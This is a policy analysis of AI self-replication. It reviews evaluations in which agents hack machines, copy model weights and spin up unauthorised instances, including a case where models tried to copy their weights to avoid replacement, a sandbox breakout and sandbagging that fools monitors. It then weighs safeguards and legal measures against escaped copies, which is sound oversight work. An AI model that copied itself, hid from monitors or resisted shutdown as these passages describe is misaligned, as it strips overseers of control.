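Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a larger set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. It has 20 groups of tasks covering four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on new computers, and keeping it running there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). For that score, the model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. If attempts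 are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing such a test.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. It cautioned that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told.

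Scores on separate tasks can mislead because an agent must complete every step to replicate. Suppose replication takes five independent steps. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time will complete all five in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its attempts. At 60% per step, the figure is 0.6⁵, or 8%. A regulator who saw only the average score of 60% might think the agent was much closer to replicating itself than it was.

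But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably are not. An agent that has completed four steps is likely to be capable and facing an easy target, so its chance at the fifth is better than average, which would make the true figure higher than 8%. The true figure could also be lower, because an agent may lose track of a long task and do worse at the end than if it had started fresh.

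The calculation also assumes only one attempt at each step. If the agent can try each step three times, and the attempts are independent, a 60% chance becomes 94%, and the chance of completing all five steps rises from 8% to 72%. But outside a laboratory, failed attempts may alert defenders, and an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries. Finding out which of these effects matters most requires a test of the whole sequence.

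### The whole sequence, on instruction

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran such tests. In the title of their first paper, from December 2024, they said that frontier AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Fudan team's 2025 paper found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate from start to finish. One system, built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of runs.

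The agents in these tests already had access to the place where the copy would run and did not have to steal protected weights. Whether they crossed the red line in the 2024 Beijing statement depends on what counts as human approval and assistance. The Fudan agents replicated without assistance, but the researchers had told them to do it, which is hard to distinguish from approval. The papers are good evidence that models can copy themselves, but they don't provide evidence that a model would escape.

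Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, made the task harder in May 2026 by requiring agents to hack into the target machine first. Each agent then had to copy a model's weights and software onto that machine and start the model. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments with different models, targets and wordings of the instruction.

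| Model | Whose weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
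| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Air and colleagues emphasise the rates that exclude refusals. These are the right rates for judging ability, because somebody determined to spread a model could often get around its refusals. The rates for all runs are closer to what an ordinary user would see. Excluding refusals more than doubles GPT-5.4's rate, so a regulator would need to say in advance which rate it will use.

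The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. However, neither Claude nor GPT copied itself. Their weights stayed on their developers' servers while the agents installed Qwen, whose weights are public. These results show that a hosted model can spread a different model, but they do not show that it could access its own weights.

The Qwen results also show why separate scores are a poor guide to overall success. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse. Only about 40% of those runs then found the model's files, and about 73% of the runs that found them ended with a working copy. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall 19%. They can be multiplied because each counts only the runs that had completed the previous stage, whereas RepliBench tests each skill from a fresh start.

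The researchers then tested whether copies could make further copies. Starting from a copy made in an earlier run, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction. The researchers ended the experiment there, with the last copy still working. This single demonstration shows that such spread is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

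All the targets were easy to break into, because each had one simple vulnerability and no defences. The researchers had also rented machines powerful enough to run the model. An agent on the open internet would have to find a suitable machine itself and avoid the owner's notice. But Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre chip, so it has many more possible hosts than a frontier model would.

A model could also reproduce by training a new model instead of copying its own weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), the newest of these experiments, tested whether nine leading models could write a program that trains a new model, which can then write the program again. Five of them wrote one that worked for at least two generations. The new models had only about a million parameters and could do nothing except reproduce. Hintze concludes that it is still technically and economically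 infeasible for a large model to train a capable successor this way, and that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect.

This kind of reproduction matters more for how lawmakers write a rule than for how urgently they need one. A ban on unauthorised copies of a model's weights would not cover offspring with different weights. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order comes closer to covering them because it extends to later models trained largely on the first model's outputs.

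### Copying without being told to

Most evidence about whether models tend to copy themselves comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which agents ran an online service under heavy load. Their instructions were to bring response times back to normal, and did not mention copying. The agents could start more instances of their own service using Kubernetes, a program that manages software across a group of machines, and they had a manual for it. The lab ran the test ten times on each of 21 model variants.

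Ten of the variants started new instances in every run, and three never did. Starting instances is little cause for alarm in itself, because the task required three and a human administrator would have started them too. The researchers therefore also counted how often an agent started more than three. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both had a replication rate of 100%, but Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded three instances, while Qwen2.5-72B did every time.

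Zhang and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory, conclude that a replication success rate is a poor measure of risk. They are right about this test, but their paper reports largely the same experiments as the laboratory's own reports, with the same figures. A regulator should not count the paper and the reports as independent confirmation of each other.

In a variation, the researchers told four of the models that they were not allowed to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in two runs out of ten, down from nine. Qwen3-32B still replicated in nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 starting new instances in all ten runs, though never more than the task needed. This variation gives more useful evidence of a tendency to replicate, since agents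 that replicated were acting against an instruction. But the instruction also conflicted with the task, and a model that broke it may have given the task priority.

The researchers then added a threat to shut down and replace an agent that failed. The replication rate for o4-mini rose from 20% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues call this a "concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake", but each test had ten runs, so the increase amounts to one run.

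The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), made the threat part of the test environment. An automatic process kept removing instances of a service that the agent was instructed to keep continuously available. Adding instances to the existing group helped only briefly, because the process kept removing them. The solution was to set up a new, separate group, which the researchers call an escape.

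Fourteen of the 21 model variants never found it, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, found it in 70% of runs. Many agents kept adding instances instead. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been restrained in the earlier test, exceeded three instances in 90% of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash created 90 instances across its ten runs. Eleven variants exceeded three instances in at least three runs, which fits Zhang and colleagues' main finding that over half of agents show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

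That headline is overstated. It is unclear how many instances are excessive when something keeps deleting them. The researchers treat the escape as both the correct answer to the task and a sign of danger. The test cannot show whether an agent was protecting itself or following the instruction to protect the service. Liu and colleagues used models from mid-2025 or earlier for this test, though they tested newer ones, such as GPT-5.2, elsewhere in their report.

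Few of these results meet the definition of self-replication used for halt orders. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges that the hosted models, such as Claude and GPT, did not copy their weights, because each new instance sent its requests to the developer's servers. The developer could have stopped all of these instances by closing one account. The open-weight models did start complete copies of themselves, but inside a cluster whose owner could delete them.

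In a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, which Air and colleagues cite, frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that their developer planned to replace them. This behavior is closer to what a regulator should worry about. Real incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion and an earlier episode in which Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of a sandbox, have not gone that far.

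### Why the results seem to conflict

| Test | Was the model told to replicate? | What it copied | Where | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, in AISI's later results | Yes, one step at a time | Nothing from start to finish | Simplified, controlled tasks | Above 60% for two models |
| Fudan University | Yes | Its own public weights | A place it could already use | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
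| Shanghai AI Lab, heavy load | No | Its own service, without weights for hosted models | One cluster | 0% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Liu and colleagues, removal of instances | No | The same | One cluster | 0% to 70% set up a separate group |
| Air and colleagues | Yes | Qwen's public weights | Deliberately weak machines | Up to 81% |

These results are compatible. Current agents can often install a model whose weights they can access, and they sometimes start more instances than anyone wanted when doing so helps with an assigned task. None of these tests shows a frontier model stealing its own protected weights, installing them on a stranger's machine and remaining there unnoticed.

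The missing part, whether a hosted model can reach its own weights, is also the hardest for outsiders to test. It depends on the developer's security as well as on the model, so a test with public weights cannot measure it. An evaluator would need to work inside the company or build a realistic imitation of its systems with a harmless file in place of the weights.

### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

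The leading developers have given replication less weight in their own rules even as models' measured ability to replicate has risen. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication as one of the abilities that would require its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter level of protection. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

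OpenAI similarly moved replication from its tracked categories to a research category in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, so a finding that a model can replicate itself no longer delays its release.

There is a reasonable case for this, since a mediocre model that copies itself may do little harm, and the abilities that would make its copies dangerous, such as hacking, have their own thresholds. But those thresholds, which measure what a single model can do, don't account for how much harder it is to recover from a mistake once copies are running on machines that nobody has identified. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, still has its signatories assess replication.

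The change also matters for the American bills. If replication tests no longer affect release decisions, a developer has less reason to run them often or publish the results, so an official looking for evidence may have to order new tests.

### A trigger that a regulator could defend

Of these researchers, only those at the Shanghai AI Laboratory propose a numerical threshold for replication. They calculate a safety score:

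safety score = 1 − R × (½ × O + ½ × N)

R is the share of runs in which the model replicates, O is the share in which it makes more copies than the task requires, and N is the total number of copies, scaled to between 0 and 1. A score below 0.4 would put the model in a "yellow zone", where it would need stronger safeguards before release. The laboratory also describes a red zone, in which the developer would suspend work, but says no sandbox test can show when a model has reached it.

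The score would be a bad basis for a halt order because it measures wasteful copying better than it measures escape. Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in every run but never made more than three copies, so it scores about 0.95. A model that quietly set up one copy of itself on an outside server in every run would score at least as well, although it would be far more dangerous than one that started ten unnecessary instances in its owner's cluster.

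A better trigger would treat ability and tendency separately. To test ability, the evaluator would tell the model to replicate, switch off its refusals as far as possible, and require it to gain access to another machine without help and set up a working copy of itself there. Success would justify limited measures, such as stronger security for the weights and no unsupervised network access. It would not be enough to justify a complete halt, because copying itself on instruction doesn't show that a model tends to do so unprompted.

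To test whether a model tends to copy itself, the evaluator would give it long, ordinary jobs with its normal safeguards on and an explicit instruction not to set up copies elsewhere. The jobs should be possible without copying, so that the model does not face the conflict built into the Shanghai tests. Even one working copy on another machine should then be enough to justify a provisional halt, provided that a second evaluator could confirm it from the records and rule out that a misconfigured test or a person had caused it.

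The rule would also have to set the number of runs. A model that never replicates in ten runs could still have a true replication rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Evaluators would need about 300 runs with no successes to conclude that the rate is below 1%. For the ability test, where the rate itself matters, ten successes in 50 runs would put the true rate between roughly 11% and 33%. A decision based on that result would be easier to defend in court if the threshold were 10% than if it were 20%. Each copy took a little under an hour in the demonstration across four countries, and evaluators can run many tests at once, so 300 runs are affordable for a model of that size. Frontier models and longer jobs would cost more.

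The developer should not run the tests alone, since it could lose a product over the result. The licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act would be the natural choice to run them too, and a government body such as AISI should repeat any test that could lead to an order. The regulator should publish the success criteria beforehand but keep the exact tasks secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. This evidence would not count under the AI Kill Switch Act.

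A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. AISI found that models told to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities can do so, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model doing a complex task. It had not caught a model deliberately underperforming during a test without being told to. Mistakes by evaluators can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, better supporting software alone raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points.

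Refusals can mislead in the same way. In Hintze's experiment, the provider's filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 when it was asked directly for a self-replicating program. The same model, working as Hintze's coding assistant, had already written every such program in the study. An evaluator who tried only the direct request would have recorded a safe result.

Tests can also overstate a model's tendency to copy itself, because the model may recognise an exercise and assume that it has permission. Its developer would make this argument in court, but the argument is weaker if the test explicitly forbids copying or looks like ordinary work.

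A test in which a model copies itself is much stronger evidence than one in which it fails, because the model may have failed only because the evaluators prompted it badly or because it recognised the test. So if a suspension lasts until an evaluator finds no unauthorised copying, the order should specify the number of test runs and require monitoring after the model returns to service.

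## Measures to keep a model from copying itself

To set up a copy of itself, a model needs its weights, a machine that can run them and, if the machine is rented, an account and money to pay for it. Whoever controls each of these could refuse to provide it, and a law could require them to refuse.

| What a copy needs | Measure | Who would be bound | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
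| The weights | Secure storage and a limit on outgoing data | Developers, and cloud companies that host their models | The inventory of copies, and whether a trial transfer of a harmless file sets off the alarm |
| A machine | Identity checks on people who rent computing power | Cloud providers and chip sellers | Customer records, picked at random |
| An account | A named person who answers for it, and a verified identity for any agent using it | Cloud providers and organisations that use agents | Whether that person can be reached and knows what the account is doing |
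| Money | A record of who pays, and a spending limit that only a person can raise | The same | Whether spending stops at the limit |

An agent that breaks into somebody else's computer skips the last two rows, so the weights are the most important point to protect.

### Guarding the weights

The usual yardstick comes from the research organisation RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand:

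1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal gangs and insiders
4. the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies
5. the same agencies' top-priority operations

RAND designed its security levels with human thieves in mind, but a model working inside its developer's systems is more like an employee, because it may already hold passwords and have permission to run programs near the weights. RAND's level 3 measures against insiders therefore matter even to a developer that does not expect an attack by a foreign intelligence agency. They include keeping the weights in few places, giving few people access and recording every use.

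Anthropic announced stricter security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic did not claim that this would stop sophisticated insiders, and a capable model with internal access could resemble such an insider. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had fixed the flaws that had let its agents reach the internet, which also closes an obvious way out for weights. Neither statement includes figures that outsiders can check.

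Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate weight security as "medium" in readiness, meaning it still needs significant effort to work in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt, and call their ratings preliminary. They also list models that run only on particular hardware, so a stolen copy would be of little use elsewhere. Restricting models this way would be the best protection against self-replication, but they rate it "low" because no working prototype exists.

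U.S. lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to secure model weights but have not enacted such a requirement. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to meet cybersecurity standards, and would have let a new Commerce Department office verify compliance. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. The less demanding Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, described in the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), would direct the National Security Agency to write a security "playbook" against foreign adversaries.

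The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on unpublished model weights and set baseline security requirements for some foreign data centres, according to JD Supra (2025). The department repealed most of the rule in November 2026 and acknowledged that it had never enforced the rule.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Frontier model weights are large, so limiting the rate of outgoing data can make them slow to copy. One terabyte of weights would take just under three hours to transfer at 100 megabytes a second, but about twelve days at 1 megabyte a second.

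How disruptive this is depends on what else has to use the connection. A chatbot sends a user perhaps 200 characters a second, at about one byte each.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for one terabyte to leave | Text replies the connection can carry at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2 hours 47 minutes | 500,000 |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 50,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 5,000 |

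Real traffic carries some overhead, so the last column is generous. Even so, a text service can operate under a strict limit if the developer applies it to each group of servers separately. A hundred groups limited to 1 megabyte a second each could together carry 500,000 replies, while copying the weights out of any one group would still take twelve days. The developer would also have to monitor the total across all groups. A strict limit suits images and video much less well, since one picture may use up a full second of the allowance.

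Deliberate transfers of weights also become slow. At 1 megabyte a second, sending a new model to ten data centres, one after another, would take almost four months. Developers would need a faster channel for approved transfers, and inspectors should examine that channel most closely, checking who can open it and whether the records match the inventory of copies.

At a limit of 1 megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes about twelve days to transfer, but the delay helps only if somebody acts during it. At OpenAI, eight days passed between the alert of 27 June and the discovery that agents had taken over an internal service. About 69% of such a file could have been transferred in that time. The limit therefore has to come with an alarm that stops the transfer automatically and lets staff restart it after they have checked it.

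A limit on outbound network traffic protects smaller models much less. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill 54 gigabytes and could be copied out in 15 hours at one megabyte per second. The limit also does not stop a person from carrying the weights out of the building on a disk, or a model from starting a copy on another machine inside the protected area. It is pointless for an open-weight model because the weights are already public.

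### Who is renting the machine

A know-your-customer rule would make cloud providers find out who rents their machines. Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose one for foreign customers, which it did in January 2024. Under the proposal (Justia, 2024), American providers would have had to verify the identity of any foreigner who opened or kept an account. The order also called for information on the means and source of payment.

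Nearly three years later, there is no sign of a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no step after consultation closed in April 2024. The proposal rested partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Its other basis, the 2021 order, is still among those cited in a March 2026 notice on the continuing cyber emergency (Federal Register, 2026). The department could therefore probably still finalize the identity checks, but the part about training large AI models would be harder to justify.

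S. 5616 would have put similar checks into statute and extended them to sellers of advanced chips. For each foreign customer, the seller or provider would have had to record:

- the name and internet address
- the place where the customer would use the product
- the people who ultimately own the customer
- anything that might pose a national security risk, which it would also have to report

The bill also had a halt power, which would have let the new office prohibit a model's release after a review of up to 90 days. But the office could have considered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it could not have prohibited a release solely because the model copied itself.

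The checks now in force come from export controls meant to keep computing power from China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip sales to China only if the recipient screens for unauthorised remote users. Under a broader rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will give companies from China and other listed countries remote access to computing power above a threshold, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers may have to find out about their customers' customers, because the rule also covers services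 sold through intermediaries.

That last feature would help trace a copy, since an agent might rent from a reseller. However, the threshold is so high that the rule is nearly irrelevant to self-replication. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One of the models that copied itself in Palisade's tests needs only one data-centre chip. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s to hold its weights, so more than 50 copies of it could run below the threshold. ControlAI's proposed licence for cloud providers would start at 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s, which is lower but still too high.

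The rule may not survive a legal challenge either, because it rests on the same doubtful authority over cloud services as the June directive against Anthropic's models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the export-control bureau had itself urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority.

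A rule aimed at self-replication would have no size threshold, or a very low one, and would cover domestic customers. That would put a large burden on students and small firms who rent one chip for an afternoon. A sensible compromise would be to require a verified person and means of payment on every account that can rent data-centre chips, and to ask only large customers about ownership and purpose.

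### Whether a provider could recognise a program

All these rules assume that the customer is a person or a company. S. 5616 defined a "person" as an individual or entity, and a running copy of a model is neither. The legal customer would be whoever's name is on the account, even if that person did not know what an AI agent was doing with it.

A cloud provider could not tell much from an account's behaviour about whether a model was operating it. Companies routinely use software to rent machines, start programs on them and shut them down, at any hour and far faster than a person could type. A provider that blocked every customer who looked automated would lose its best customers. Checking a customer's identity when an account is opened does not help if an agent later uses an honest customer's account.

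Providers could instead require a person's confirmation at a few important steps, such as opening an account, renting data-centre chips for the first time, or going over a spending limit. Most businesses could tolerate this because these steps are rare. The person would have to confirm with something the agent does not control, such as a physical security key. An inspector could also pick accounts at random, call the person responsible and ask what the rented machines are for.

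This would catch an agent using its employer's account without permission. It would do much less to stop a person who wants to spread a model and will confirm everything, although investigators would have that person's name.

### Identity papers for agents

Businesses can also detect copies that arrive on their own networks. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, addresses such detection. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) dates the bill's introduction to 9 September, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it as awaiting formal introduction the following week.

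The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards on how an organisation can:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems
- verify who built and who operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word
- monitor agents as they work, including for data theft and for going beyond their approved limits
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time

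Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs. NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be mandatory for federal agencies and contractors and voluntary for most other organisations.

Staff with an inventory of approved agents could have detected the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created, because the accounts would have matched nothing on it. Inspectors could run the same check without judging how dangerous a model is.

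A rogue copy will not register itself, so an identity standard is useful only where systems turn away agents without valid credentials. Each credential also has to be tied to one agent on one machine, or a copy could use the original's. The bill's sponsors and supporters say little about either point. GoDaddy's legal chief comes closest, speaking of knowing which agent is acting, who stands behind it and "whether its credentials are valid". GoDaddy, Infoblox and Palo Alto Networks all support the bill, and all three sell internet or security services that such standards could make more popular. NIST should therefore take advice from others too, though the companies' interest is no reason to reject the bill.

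The larger gap is that the standard would be voluntary. The most attractive host for a copy is a powerful, badly run machine, and its owner is the least likely to comply. Congress could require cloud providers to meet the standard for the machines they rent out, which would cover many owners at once. Senator Mark Warner's bill, which Axios also describes, would instead have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

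### Banning the act of replication

Several proposals would prohibit replication outright, but such a ban is hard to draft. ControlAI's briefing does not define replication, and its rule against escaping a designated environment would apply "even with authorisation" if the regulator thought the design unsafe. A developer could not tell from the briefing whether its ordinary operations were legal.

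A workable ban on self-copying might prohibit anyone from operating an AI system that sets up a working copy of itself on a machine without approval from both the person responsible for the system and the machine's owner. Most of the difficulty is in defining "approval", because authorised copying is routine.

| Event | Should the ban apply? | What the wording has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting software starts more copies of a model when demand rises | No | People may give approval in advance, for a maximum number of copies in named places |
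| An owner tells an agent to install an open-weight model on the owner's second server | No | One person can be both operator and machine owner |
| An evaluator tells a model to copy itself inside a closed test | No | The exemption ends if a copy starts outside the test |
| An agent doing another job puts its own weights on a rented server | Yes | Approval of the job is not approval of the copy |
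| An agent installs a different model on a stranger's machine | Yes | "Itself" is too narrow, as in Palisade's tests, where Claude installed Qwen |
| An agent trains a successor with new weights | Under a separate rule | "Copy" does not describe it |

The ban must also make a person or company liable, because a program cannot pay a fine or go to prison. Someone who deliberately sends a model onto strangers' computers is probably breaking hacking laws already, so the ban would add most where nobody intended the copy. In those cases, lawmakers would have to hold the operator or developer responsible without proof of intent, as they often do for pollution. This liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent copies, but an equally strong reason to hide any that get out. A much lower fine for companies that report quickly would reduce the incentive to hide them.

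### Banning the ability

A ban on models *able* to replicate is attractive because it would apply before anything went wrong. The red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing in 2024 take this form. Such a ban is very hard to draft, because replication uses the everyday skills of a system administrator, which are finding files, moving them to another machine, installing software, starting a service and checking that it responds. Businesses pay for agents that do this work, and a developer could not remove a model's ability to install another model without also removing its ability to install a database.

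A model taught to refuse to copy itself still has the skill to do it, as GPT-5.4's results in Palisade's tests showed. Lawmakers could set a threshold score on a replication test, but the score would change with the software around the model, so the same weights might be legal until somebody attached a better tool. The ban would also come late, because open-weight models have already replicated on instruction and no law will remove that ability. These problems illustrate why Barnett and colleagues, whose examples of capability thresholds include autonomous replication, rate the definition of such thresholds as less ready than compute thresholds.

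A narrower ban could cover only models able to escape from their own developer's systems. But whether a model can escape depends on how secure those systems are, so the ban would become a rule about security.

### Requiring safeguards

A third kind of law would make it an offence to run a frontier model without adequate protection against copying, even if no copy ever appears.

| What the law prohibits | Evidence an official needs | When it can be enforced | Where it fails |
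|---|---|---|---|
| The act | A working copy, and no approval for it | After the copy exists | Nobody finds the copy, or nobody can say whose it is |
| The ability | A test result | Before release | It covers useful agents and models already published |
| Inadequate safeguards | An inspection of the developer's systems | At any time | It does not bind people who run open-weight models |

The safeguards rule is the easiest to enforce because there are few developers, their locations are known, and an inspector can identify missing safeguards without having to catch a model copying itself. "Adequate" is too vague to stand alone, as the *LabMD* ruling on "reasonable" data security suggests. The law or its regulations should specify the duties: an up-to-date inventory of every copy, approval by two people before weights are moved, an automatic cutoff when outgoing data exceeds a limit, and a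 yearly test in which an inspector tries to send out a harmless file. The licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act could serve as inspectors.

Congress could also ban the act of self-replication in case the safeguards fail. A model's ability to replicate is better used to decide how strict its safeguards must be. A model that reliably copies itself in tests would need a lower data limit and no unsupervised network access, but its developer could still sell it for server maintenance.

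## Shutting down copies that are already outside the developer's control

A halt order to a developer stops only the copies that the developer runs. To stop copies running elsewhere, an authority has to find each machine or cut off the hardware, accounts and money that the copies depend on. Its chances of success depend on how the copies got out and how large a machine each one needs.

### Escaped, stolen and published copies

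| Kind of copy | Who runs it | What an authority could do | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped: the model set it up without approval | Possibly nobody, since the machine's owner may not know | Tell the owner or cloud provider, and get a court order if they refuse to act | Machines abroad, and machines nobody has identified |
| Stolen: a person took the weights | The thief, or a buyer | Arrest the thief and seize the machines under hacking and trade-secret laws | A foreign intelligence agency |
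| Lawfully published | Anyone who downloaded it | Order the developer to stop distributing it | Copies already downloaded, unless a new law bans having or using them |

The law is simplest for an escaped copy. Nobody has a right to run it, and the owner of a hijacked machine will usually want it gone, so the main problem is finding the machine. Someone who steals a copy will hide it and pay to keep it running. Many holders of a published model are easy to find, but they broke no law by downloading it. If a thief posts stolen weights online, arresting the thief will not remove the copies other people have downloaded.

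Criminals can also combine models that different companies control. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial firms. A hacker from China allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, he then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Anthropic could close his account, but no company could cut off his access to DeepSeek if he ran it from downloaded weights.

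### How soon a halted capability can be downloaded

Even if no copy of a halted model ever gets out, another developer may publish an equally capable model. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model. The gap across all abilities is shorter. Epoch AI found in May that it had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

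Government testers get similar figures. Britain's AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The US agency CAISI rated GLM-5.2 (released June 2026) level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. But it also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

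The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that it is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If that correction applied to Epoch's figure of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in hacking, an equally capable one could be available to download between early December 2026 and early January 2027. An indefinite ban on Fable 5 alone would therefore have delayed attackers by about half a year. A halt might lengthen the lag, since other developers could no longer train their models on the halted model's answers. But if every American developer stopped while open-weight developers abroad continued, open-weight models would catch up.

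Half a year is still useful if defenders use the time to repair software. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. The model's developer cannot remove that ability from copies other people hold, and safeguards are little help because those people can bypass them.

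### What a copy costs to run

An escaped copy has to keep a machine running, stay connected to the network and avoid being noticed by the machine's owner. If it rents the machine, it also needs an income. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes a scenario of this kind. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) cites it for the idea of an AI that spreads over the internet and coordinates its copies.

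The cost of renting processors is a real obstacle to running a large model. Sixteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough for one terabyte of weights and 280 gigabytes of working memory. Running them all day takes 16 × 24 = 384 processor-hours, so each additional dollar in the hourly price per processor adds $384 to the daily bill. Prices vary by provider and contract, so the table shows a range of illustrative prices.

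| Price per processor-hour | Daily cost of a one-terabyte model on 16 processors | Daily cost of a small model on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $384 | $24 |
| $2 | $768 | $48 |
| $4 | $1,536 | $96 |
| $8 | $3,072 | $192 |

At $2 an hour, the large copy would have to earn $768 a day, or about $280,000 a year, to keep running. A model that could do a programmer's work around the clock might earn that much honestly, but it would need clients and a way to get paid. Fraud or extortion might pay more, but would give the police and the victims a reason to look for it.

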